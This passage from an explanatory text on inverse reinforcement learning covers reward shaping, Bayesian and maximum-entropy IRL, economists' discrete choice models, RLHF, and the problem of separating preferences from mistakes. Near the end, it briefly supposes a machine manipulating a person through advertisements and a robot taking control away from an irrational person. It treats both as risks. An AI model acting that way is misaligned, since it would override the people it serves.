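Along any path, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The first move adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$ after discounting, and so on, with each move cancelling the term left over from the one before. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so riding in circles doesn't increase it. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, and the best one stays best.

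The same result limits what an observer can learn from behaviour. In the earlier example of two rooms with free passage, a person might get 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A. Adding the bonus with $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$ gives her an extra 9 for moving from A to B, but takes away 1 for staying in B and 10 for leaving it. Her total reward is then 9 for entering B, 0 for staying there, and $-9$ for leaving. The original reward describes someone who enjoys being in B, while the new one describes someone who enjoys walking into it. If both people have a discount factor of 0.9, they will make the same choices in every building that could be made from these two rooms, including one with a charge at the door.

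This ambiguity is therefore less serious than the one about the size of the gap, because a robot that picked the wrong reward function would still give good advice about actions as long as the discount factor stayed the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling the reward, adding potential-based bonuses is the only change that is safe whatever the transition probabilities are. Other changes can be safe too if the observer knows the environment and it never changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

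### Matching the expert without knowing her reward

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by matching the expert's performance instead of recovering her reward function.

They assumed that her reward is a weighted sum of known features, each between 0 and 1, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. For any policy $\pi$, let $\mu(\pi)$ be the list of feature totals it can expect to collect, with later steps discounted as usual. The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$: multiply each total by its weight and add. If a learned policy $\tilde\pi$ collects nearly the same totals as the expert, with $\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\| \leq \epsilon$, then

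$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\leq\; \|w\| \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\leq\; \epsilon$$

for *every* permitted set of weights, including her real ones. A driver who spends the same share of time in each lane as the expert, and has as many collisions, does about as well as the expert by any standard built from those features.

The program finds such a policy with a loop much like Ng and Russell's. Each time through, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. Once the widest margin falls below $\epsilon$, the expert beats the best policy on the list by less than $\epsilon$ under any permitted reward. The designer can then inspect the list and choose a policy, or let the program pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that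 make the average totals match the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that with $k$ features it is enough to watch

$$m \;\geq\; \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations to succeed with probability $1 - \delta$. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge world is no harder than a small one if the features are the same. The guarantee is cautious, though. With 15 features, $\gamma = 0.9$, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 1 on a scale where the most anyone could earn is 10, it asks for about 19,000 demonstrations.

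In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where moves went astray 30% of the time, the program came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Three programs that copied the expert's actions needed many more or never came that close. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous, and the program reproduced each style recognisably. The table gives the results for collisions, and its first two columns show roughly the share of driving time spent in a collision.

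| Style shown to the program | Driver's collisions | Program's collisions | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid other cars | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, swerving to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane, swerving to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

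The weights mostly make sense, but the last row shows why Abbeel and Ng gave no guarantees about them. The driver in the middle lane ignored the other cars, and the program gave collisions a small positive weight, as if the driver slightly preferred them. The error did no harm on this road, but if the road were empty except for one parked car, a program that planned with those weights would have a slight reason to hit it.

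The guarantee is likewise limited to the surroundings in which the expert gave her demonstrations and the features the designer thought to include. If the true reward contains something those features miss, the loss grows in proportion to the size of what is missing. However, the proof doesn't require the expert to be optimal, because the program matches whatever performance she achieves, even if she makes mistakes.

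Researchers have applied this standard to IRL in general. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* advises against comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number, because rescaled rewards produce the same behaviour and nearly identical rewards can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states where two policies differ is no better, since one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. The survey recommends *inverse learning error*, the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, measured by the true reward. How informative this error is depends on the environment where it is measured. With a free door, a robot that believed the gap was 0.05 and one that believed it was 1 would both have zero error.

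### Changing the surroundings

Matching a person's observed behaviour isn't enough to predict how they will act under new conditions. Cao and colleagues note that the economist Robert Lucas made this point about public policy in 1976. The remedy is to watch the same person in more than one setting.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much this helps. They separated two reasons why behaviour fails to determine a reward. The first is notational, because adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does in any environment. They compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents, and rescale every reward so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. The second reason is that the agent hasn't yet faced choices that would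 distinguish between the remaining possible rewards, and experiments can supply those choices.

If the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely, they can measure rewards much as economists use lotteries to measure the strength of a preference. The experimenter first offers pairs of states, as in the two rooms, and eliminates the loser of each pair until one best state and one worst state remain. Then, for each other state, the agent chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. By adjusting $\alpha$, the experimenter finds the point at which the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ states and accuracy $\epsilon$. For 100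 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 are enough. A reward of zero in every state still fits every result, but Amin and Singh exclude it because an agent with no preferences could behave in any way.

They accept that nobody has such control over another agent's world, and they also tested a weaker experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Given the agent's full policy in a single maze, Ng and Russell's program misjudged at least one square by more than 5, even with the best maze and penalty found in many tries. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible reduced the worst error to 0.27 after 25 mazes. Randomly chosen mazes left an error of 0.97, so varying the mazes helped a good deal even without careful selection.

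When there are only two rooms, Amin and Singh's scale from 0 to 1 gives the worse room 0 and the better one 1, whatever the gap between them was. By their standard, the person with a gap of 0.05 and the person with a gap of 1 have the same reward function, although they should do opposite things at a door that charges 1. Scale doesn't matter while the reward function includes everything relevant, because rescaling then changes the charges along with the rewards, but it does matter when the robot adds a charge from outside the reward function. The observer then has to see the person weigh the rooms against that charge. If she pays 0.40 at the door but refuses to pay 0.50, the gap is between 0.044 and 0.056.

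Cao and colleagues studied an agent whose rewards may depend on its actions and who gets a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. The agent therefore takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. This is the Boltzmann-rational choice that many IRL methods assume. They proved that an observer of a single setting can pick any long-run values for the states and find exactly one reward that fits both those values and the agent's behaviour. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $n \times k$ rewards to find, but the policy supplies only $n \times (k-1)$ independent facts, which leaves $n$ numbers free. The rewards that fit the behaviour differ by a shaping bonus, so behaviour in one setting can't separate what the agent gets now from what it expects later.

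An observer can determine the reward function up to an unknown constant by seeing the policies for the same reward under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities. For example, the person who likes being in B and the person who likes arriving in B are indistinguishable at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5, moving to B is worth 1 to the first person and 9 to the second, so a penalty of 5 for moving there will deter only the first. Transition probabilities are easier to vary than discount factors. An observer can rearrange someone's kitchen but can't make her less patient, and comparing her with an impatient neighbour only works if the two have the same reward function. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two settings are too alike, small errors in the estimated policies lead to large errors in the reward.

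Their agent's choices also reveal the size of the gap between the two rooms, which a perfect maximiser's choices do not. With a free door and a weight of 1 on unpredictability, the agent picks B about 51% of the time when the gap is 0.05 and about 71% of the time when it is 1. An observer can infer the gap from these frequencies only if the weight is known, because an agent with a gap of 1 and a weight of 20 also picks B about 51% of the time.

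## Inferring preferences from imperfect choices

An observer who assumes that people choose perfectly cannot treat a choice as a mistake. Suppose the owner from the coffee example makes coffee on nine mornings and tea on the tenth, with both available and nothing else changed. If she always takes the best action, the observer must infer from the nine mornings that coffee is at least as good to her as tea, and from the tenth that tea is at least as good as coffee, so the two must be exactly equal. The observer therefore has to give zero probability to every reward function that ranks coffee above tea. A hundred more mornings of coffee can't raise that probability, because each update multiplies the existing value, which is zero.

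In longer tasks, a single mistake may rule out almost every reward function. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imperfect behaviour may be optimal only for a trivial reward function, such as one that is zero everywhere. For example, turning into a dead end and backing out again is not optimal under any sensible weighting of time, fuel and safety. Ng and Russell's program allowed for such mistakes by penalising them, but the size of the penalty was a rule of thumb and did not indicate how likely a mistake was.

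### The Boltzmann rule

Most later methods assume that people choose better actions more often, not always. The usual formula is the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is again the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the owner acts as well as possible afterwards. $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows her choices approach those of the perfect maximiser.

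With only two actions, the formula depends only on $\beta$ and the difference between their values. If coffee is worth 2 more to her than tea, she makes coffee on 88% of mornings at $\beta = 1$ and on 73% at $\beta = 0.5$. Every action has a nonzero probability, so a mistaken choice makes a reward function less probable but doesn't rule it out.

The rule also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. At $\beta = 1$ she picks the worse of two options about 48% of the time when it is worse by 0.1, but less than 1% of the time when it is worse by 5. This is more plausible than assuming that she errs on a fixed share of her choices, which would make a disastrous mistake as common as a trivial one. But the rule treats mistakes as random, and people's mistakes are often biased in one direction.

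### Three mornings of coffee

Suppose a robot initially assigns equal probability to its owner preferring coffee and preferring tea, and assumes that her favourite is worth 2 more to her than the other drink. At $\beta = 1$, she makes coffee with probability 88% if she prefers it and 12% if she prefers tea. Each time she makes coffee, the odds that she prefers it are therefore multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4. After three such choices, the odds have been multiplied by about 403, and the probability that she prefers coffee has risen from 50% to about 99.8%.

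At $\beta = 0.5$, each morning multiplies the odds by only 2.7, and three mornings raise the probability to about 95%. If she then makes tea on the fourth morning, that choice offsets the evidence from one coffee, and the probability falls to 98% at $\beta = 1$ and to 88% at $\beta = 0.5$. An observer who assumed perfect choice would have to reject both hypotheses.

This calculation took the gap and $\beta$ as given, and a real observer knows neither. Suppose the robot watches for years and finds that she makes coffee on 80% of mornings. Then

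$$\beta \times \text{gap} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

As with the two rooms, more mornings would measure this product more exactly but never split it into strength of preference and reliability.

The split matters when the robot has to weigh coffee against something else. Suppose the coffee beans have run out but there is still tea, and avoiding the walk to the shop is worth 1 to her. The table shows three pairs of values that fit the 80%, and how often she would choose coffee under each pair if she had to walk to the shop for it.

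| $\beta$ | Gap between coffee and tea | Choice of coffee when it takes the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.02% |

Coffee is worth the walk in the first two rows and not in the last. As the final column shows, the robot could learn which row is right by watching her on mornings without beans, but only if she is equally reliable on both kinds of morning. If she thinks harder when a choice involves a walk in the rain, $\beta$ changes along with the options, and the robot will mistake some of the extra care for a difference in preference.

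### Bayesian IRL

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this kind of calculation from two hypotheses to all possible reward functions. The observer again starts with a prior and updates it by the *likelihood*, the probability of the recorded choices under each reward function $R$. The likelihood is the product of one Boltzmann probability for each choice:

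$$P(\text{choices} \mid R) = \prod_i \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s_i, a_i; R)\big)}{\sum_{a} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s_i, a; R)\big)}$$

Multiplying these probabilities together assumes that she follows one fixed policy and isn't trying things out to learn what she likes. The updated probabilities are called the *posterior*.

Ramachandran and Amir suggested different priors for different tasks. Under a uniform prior, every reward up to some cap is equally plausible. A Laplace prior, sharply peaked at zero, suits tasks where most states hardly matter. For adventure games in which a character searches a dungeon for treasure, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring situations, since whether a door is locked makes no difference once the character has the treasure. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method, given a complete optimal policy, returns the single most probable reward function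 under a Laplace prior, so that method's penalty on non-zero rewards amounts to assuming that people care about few things.

A posterior lets the robot act sensibly without settling on one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the *average* reward function. In the example of two rooms with a charge of 1 at the door, suppose the robot gives equal probability to gaps of 0.05 and 1. The average gap is 0.525, so moving to the better room gains $9 \times 0.525 \approx 4.7$ on average, which is more than the charge, and the robot advises her to move. This advice loses her 0.55 if the gap is really 0.05, but staying would lose her 8 if the gap is really 1.

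The average is hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir's program, PolicyWalk, estimates it with a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change and accepts it with a probability that depends on how the new function's posterior probability compares with the old one's, so it spends most of its time among probable reward functions. Finding the best policy for each proposal takes a lot of computation, so the program keeps the old policy until a change in the rewards makes it suboptimal, and then adjusts it.

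They proved that with a uniform prior the number of steps grows only about as fast as the square of the number of states, provided that the largest permitted reward shrinks as states are added. They considered this condition harmless because rescaling rewards doesn't change the best policy, but it does change the Boltzmann probabilities. Shrinking every reward while holding $\beta$ fixed has the same effect as assuming a less reliable person, so in large problems the guarantee holds only for an observer who treats each choice as weak evidence.

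In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, Bayesian IRL recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method and produced better policies. The observed agents were programs that had either stopped learning early or planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their errors didn't follow the Boltzmann rule it assumes, so Bayesian IRL tolerates some error in its model of how agents choose. These tests involved no people, though, and in 2022 Gleave and Toyer still described the method as hard to scale beyond relatively simple environments.

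The framework doesn't depend on the Boltzmann rule. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a different model of the person gives a different likelihood. Behaviour from several settings is also easy to combine. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each demonstration gets a likelihood based on the transition probabilities of its own environment, and the observer multiplies these likelihoods. An observer who watched someone in a series of mazes, as Amin and Singh proposed, could use the same method.

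### Maximum entropy IRL

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived a similar formula from the feature totals that Abbeel and Ng had matched. Many patterns of behaviour produce the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng had given no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the pattern with the highest *entropy*, $-\sum P \log P$, which increases as probability is spread more evenly. The resulting model matches the person's average totals with as few additional assumptions as possible.

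If actions have certain results, the answer is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths instead of single actions:

$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_{\text{path}})}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f_{\text{path}}$ lists the feature totals along the path, $\theta$ lists the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights absorb $\beta$, so it doesn't appear separately. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as making the person twice as reliable, so this method can't separate strength of preference from reliability either.

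Applying the Boltzmann rule to whole paths instead of single actions can change the preferences an observer infers. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, where one leaves at the first junction and the other two share a road before they divide. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann rule for single actions gives 50% to the route that leaves first and 25% to each of the others, because it splits the probability at every junction. If drivers used the three routes equally, two thirds of them would take the shared road, and an observer using the action rule with $\beta = 1$ would conclude that the routes along it were worth 0.69 more than the other route.

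To find the weights, the program starts with a guess and repeats two sweeps. A backward sweep from the possible end points computes the probability of each action. A forward sweep then computes the expected number of visits to each state. The program compares the resulting feature totals with the recorded ones, raises the weight of any feature that the person collected more of than the model predicted, and lowers the others. When the totals match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

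The two sweeps avoid listing the paths one by one, which would take time that grows exponentially with path length. When each action has only one possible result, the search also can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Each adjustment still needs a full pass over the states and actions, and the observer has to know the transition probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model taxi drivers' routes, where a map supplies those probabilities.

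When actions have random outcomes, the exact distribution over paths is generally intractable, so the 2008 method uses an approximation that makes people look fond of risk. It weights each action by the average of $\exp(\text{reward})$ over the paths that might follow, and the exponential exaggerates good outcomes. Suppose a person can have coffee at home, worth 2, or go to a café where the coffee is worth 4 but which is closed half the time, making the trip worth 0. Both options are worth 2 on average, yet the approximation predicts that she goes to the café 79% of the time. If she goes half the time, an observer using the approximation will underestimate how much she likes the café.

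In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced ordinary entropy with *causal entropy*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of her action given the state she is in. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of whole paths also counts the unpredictability of the world, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy counts only the unpredictability of her choices, given what she knows when she makes them. The solution is a Boltzmann rule at each step, with values that satisfy

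$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

This version gives the café and the kitchen 50% each.

Gleave and Toyer called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL. Unlike Bayesian IRL, it has scaled to large problems, including learning rewards from images of simple grid worlds and controlling simulated robots. But it returns only one reward function, without indicating how many others would fit the observed decisions nearly as well.

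### The economists' version

Economists had been using almost the same formulas since the 1980s. In August 2026, Pranjal Rawat and the economist John Rust, who had modelled Harold Zurcher's decisions about bus engines, published a comparison of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They explain that economists also had to account for apparent slips, since people in the same recorded situation make different choices. Economists attributed these differences to factors missing from the record.

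In a dynamic discrete choice model, the reward for an action is $R(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. The person knows the extra term $\varepsilon(a)$, called a shock, but the observer doesn't. On the morning she makes tea, she may have a sore throat. She always picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, so she never makes a mistake, but her choices look random to anyone who can't see the shocks. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale $\sigma$, the observer sees her choose each action with probability

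$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)}$$

which is the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1/\sigma$. Rawat and Rust show that the match with maximum causal entropy IRL extends to the values, because the entropy term equals the average benefit that she gets from responding to her shocks. Ramachandran and Amir's version differs slightly. Its $Q$ assumes that she will choose perfectly from the next step on, so it treats the randomness as error and doesn't allow for future shocks.

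The two readings of the same formula can lead to opposite advice. If tea has value 0 and coffee has value 2 in the formula, and $\beta = 1$, she makes tea on 12% of mornings. If the tea mornings are mistakes, she gets an average of 1.76 a morning when she chooses for herself, and a robot that always served coffee would raise this to 2. If the tea mornings are responses to things the robot can't see, choosing for herself is worth an average of $\log(e^2 + 1) \approx 2.13$, and the same robot would lower this to 2. We can't tell from her choices alone whether the robot would help or harm her. Rawat and Rust also describe a third interpretation, from the economists Matějka and McKay, in which learning about the options takes effort and people sensibly stop before they are certain.

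Economists assume that shocks follow a Gumbel distribution without claiming that they really do. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive but say that it greatly reduces the computation needed. They say the same of the assumption that shocks are independent over time, which fails when a shock persists, such as a sore throat that lasts a week.

The formula can also fit too much, whereas under perfect choice a single slip rules out nearly every reward. Cao and colleagues proved that if rewards may depend on actions, any set of choice frequencies can be fitted by some reward, and Rawat and Rust give a simple one, $\log P(a \mid s)$. For someone who makes coffee 80% of the time and tea otherwise, this reward is $-0.22$ for coffee and $-1.61$ for tea, which only restates how often she makes each.

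Economists usually assume that they know the reward for one action in every state, such as zero for staying in bed. They can then work out the other rewards from the choice frequencies, if they also know the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model will still fit a person's past behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what they do when circumstances change.

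### Corrections, comparisons and words

People also reveal what they want in ways other than demonstrations. In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed *reward-rational choice*, which applies the Boltzmann rule to many other kinds of behaviour. The designer specifies which options the person was choosing among and what each option implies about how the robot should behave. Under this rule, the person picks options with higher implied rewards more often.

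If the owner pushes the robot's arm while it carries her coffee, she has chosen that push over other pushes and over leaving the arm alone, and each option corresponds to a path for the cup. If she says "the blue mug", she has chosen those words over others, and each phrase corresponds to the actions that would satisfy it. If she compares two routes across the kitchen, the options are the routes themselves.

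Under this approach, doing nothing is also evidence. Suppose the robot carries coffee over her laptop and thinks it equally probable that she minds or doesn't. Pushing the robot's arm takes effort worth 0.5 and, if she minds, improves the path by 2. At $\beta = 1$, she pushes 82% of the time if she minds and 38% of the time if she doesn't. A push raises the probability that she minds to 68%. If she leaves the arm alone, the probability that she doesn't mind rises to 77%, so her inaction is stronger evidence than a push would have been. But she may have been looking out of the window and never considered pushing. The inference depends on the robot being right about which options she was considering, and the formula provides no check on that.

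### Asking people to choose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, applies the Boltzmann rule to choices that people make on request. They see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network that gives each answer a score $R$, to make the recorded picks as probable as possible under

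$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)}$$

and train the chatbot by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high scores. Statisticians know this formula as the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952.

Asking people to compare options removes some of the guesswork involved in watching them. The designer knows exactly which two options the person saw, whereas an observer in the kitchen has to guess what else she considered. The designer can also choose pairs that distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, instead of waiting for a useful choice to arise. Gleave and Toyer note that asking for comparisons can avoid the ambiguity of demonstrations but requires more mental effort from the person. The computation is also simpler, because each option is a finished result with its own score, so fitting the reward model doesn't involve working out what the person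 would do next.

Choices made on request introduce other errors. The owner has to drink whatever she makes in the morning, but someone comparing two answers for a stranger has little to lose by picking the worse one. That person can also judge only what the designer shows them, so if one answer contains a well-hidden error, their choice shows which answer looked better, not necessarily which was better. Tired people also press the wrong button at a fairly steady rate, whereas the formula makes such mistakes extremely rare when one answer is much better than the other. Designers can correct for this by assuming that a fixed share of choices is random.

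Asking people which answer they prefer doesn't separate strength of preference from reliability either. If people pick answer A over answer B 80% of the time, the reward model scores A 1.39 higher, whether they care a great deal or hardly at all. The ranking is the same either way, but the size of the gap matters when engineers weigh the scores against something else, often a penalty for moving the chatbot too far from the model they started with.

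The choices usually come from many people, so the randomness may also reflect disagreement among them. If eight people out of ten pick A, the score is the same whether all ten were wavering or eight firmly prefer A and two firmly prefer B. Training a chatbot to give answer A would correct for slips in the first case, but go against two people's preferences in the second.

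## Why preferences and mistakes are hard to tell apart

The methods described so far assume in advance that people make mistakes in a particular way. If the owner errs in some other way, the observer will mistake part of her error for a preference. The observer could instead try to learn how she errs from the same decisions it uses to infer her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this works only if the observer also makes assumptions that it could not learn from any amount of observation.

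### Four explanations of one person

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. One is her reward function $R$. The other is her *planner* $p$, which is whatever turns her goals into actions, including all her biases and lapses. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

To set practical difficulties aside, they assume the observer knows the person's surroundings and her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. The only task left is to split the policy back into $p$ and $R$.

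A woman silences her alarm every morning instead of getting up to exercise. When she does get up, she makes coffee rather than tea. Each row of the table gives a planner and the preferences that, combined with it, would explain her behaviour.

| How she turns goals into actions | Exercise or sleep | Coffee or tea |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly: she does what is best by her goals | Prefers sleep | Prefers coffee |
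| Perversely: she does what is worst by her goals | Prefers exercise | Prefers tea |
| Her goals have no effect on her actions | Could prefer either | Could prefer either |
| Well, except when she is half asleep | Prefers exercise | Prefers coffee |

All four rows predict exactly the same actions, so further observation cannot show which is correct, though most people would choose the last. A robot that believed the first row would let her sleep and then make coffee, while one that believed the second would wake her and make tea.

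Asking her what she prefers doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because her answers are part of her policy. If she says she wants coffee, that is also consistent with a preference for tea and a perverse planner. To learn from her answer, the observer has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth and is able to.

A person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because every reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a planner that produces her actual policy whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the resulting damage by *regret*, which is how much less a policy earns under a given reward function than the best policy would. Whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible in that environment.

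Amin and Singh could reduce the ambiguity about a perfect decision maker's goals by putting her in a new maze and watching again. More experiments can't help separate preferences from mistakes, because the policy already includes what the decision maker would do in every maze.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether choosing the simplest pair would give the sensible one. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard measure called Kolmogorov complexity.

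A planner and reward function that together produce a policy cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns a program that specifies both into a program for the policy.

Three absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. In the first, the planner ignores the reward function, which is zero everywhere. In the second, the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. In the third, the planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives $-1$ to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. A programmer could write any of the three by adding a few lines to the program for her policy.

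The sensible pair is probably longer because it has to describe her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is in each situation and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

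The policy shows what people pay, but not which part of the price is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that identifying the mistake takes information beyond the policy, because people disagree about what counts as one. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of decision theory. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

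Suppose the program for an absurd pair is 1,000,200 bits long and the program for the sensible pair is 1,010,000. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so the sensible pair starts out $2^{9800}$ times less probable. The two pairs make the same predictions, so no evidence can reduce the gap.

Even if the sensible pair turned out to be short, simplicity could not distinguish it from its opposite, in which every reward is multiplied by $-1$ and the planner multiplies the rewards by $-1$ again before using them. The opposite pair produces the same actions and its program is only a few characters longer, but an observer who chose it would believe that the person wants the opposite of what she actually wants.

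The proof depends on an assumption about programming languages, since a program that is long in one language may be short in another. A language could even use a single character for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a reward take little code, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Under that assumption, they prove that the absurd pairs are close to the minimum complexity and that the opposite pair is about as simple as the sensible one. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence, besides the examples above, is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for separating goals from errors.

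Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and the absurd pairs still had close to the lowest complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but an observer could still explain a person's behavior in half of her situations with the planner that ignores goals and in the other half with the reward for whatever she does.

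### Where a model of error could come from

Paul Christiano argues that inferring goals is hard even in the "easy" version of the problem, where the machine has unlimited data and computing power. A machine that only predicts what a person would do, and then does it, will repeat her mistakes. To make better decisions for her, it needs a model of her errors, which more accurate prediction won't provide. This argument doesn't depend on a measure of complexity.

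If a chess beginner keeps losing her queen to knights, an observer could predict her moves by assuming either that she wants to win but overlooks attacks by knights, or that she likes having her queen taken by a knight. If both models predict every move, their predictions can't show that the first is right. In chess we can choose between them because we know that players are normally trying to win. We have no similar knowledge of what a person is trying to achieve when she chooses a career or, in Christiano's example, designs a city.

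The observer could get a model of error from evidence other than the behaviour it is trying to explain. Psychologists can measure people's memory and attention in tasks where the participants' goals are hardly in doubt, such as recalling as many digits as possible for money. The observer could then use these measurements to interpret choices where the goals are unknown. This assumes that the participants wanted the money and that they make similar errors elsewhere. Both assumptions are plausible, but the observer has to make them in advance rather than infer them from the data.

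In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns learning the planner and the reward function together, from one stream of data, while favoring pairs that are jointly simple. It doesn't apply to an observer who learns the planner in a separate step. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical difficulties.

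Evidence about how a person reaches her decisions could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may think she is ahead and want his money, or she may think she is behind and want to win his affection by letting him win. The two goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether it worked out the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. The engineer would still have to know what each variable stood for, which is much harder to establish in a human brain.

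In *Human Compatible*, Russell replies that people work out what others want despite their errors every day. He told 80,000 Hours that people interpret behaviour in terms of purpose so naturally that they often do it subconsciously, although they sometimes get it wrong. If a friend walks into a glass door, people don't conclude that she wanted to bang her head.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements and often agree on them. They think this is because people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest. This view is compatible with Russell's reply. People's success in everyday life is good evidence that workable assumptions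 exist, but it doesn't show an engineer what they are. It is also weaker evidence where people disagree, for example about whether someone who works every weekend is ambitious or unable to stop.

The choice of assumptions matters most when the machine can influence the person. Suppose it shows her an advertisement and she buys the product. If the machine assumes that purchases reveal preferences, it will conclude that she wanted the product and show her more advertisements. If it assumes that some advertisements exploit weaknesses, it may conclude that it manipulated her. Recognising her errors is also risky, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann warn, a robot trying to satisfy an irrational person's preferences would have reason to take control away from her.

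### Misreading options, information and plans

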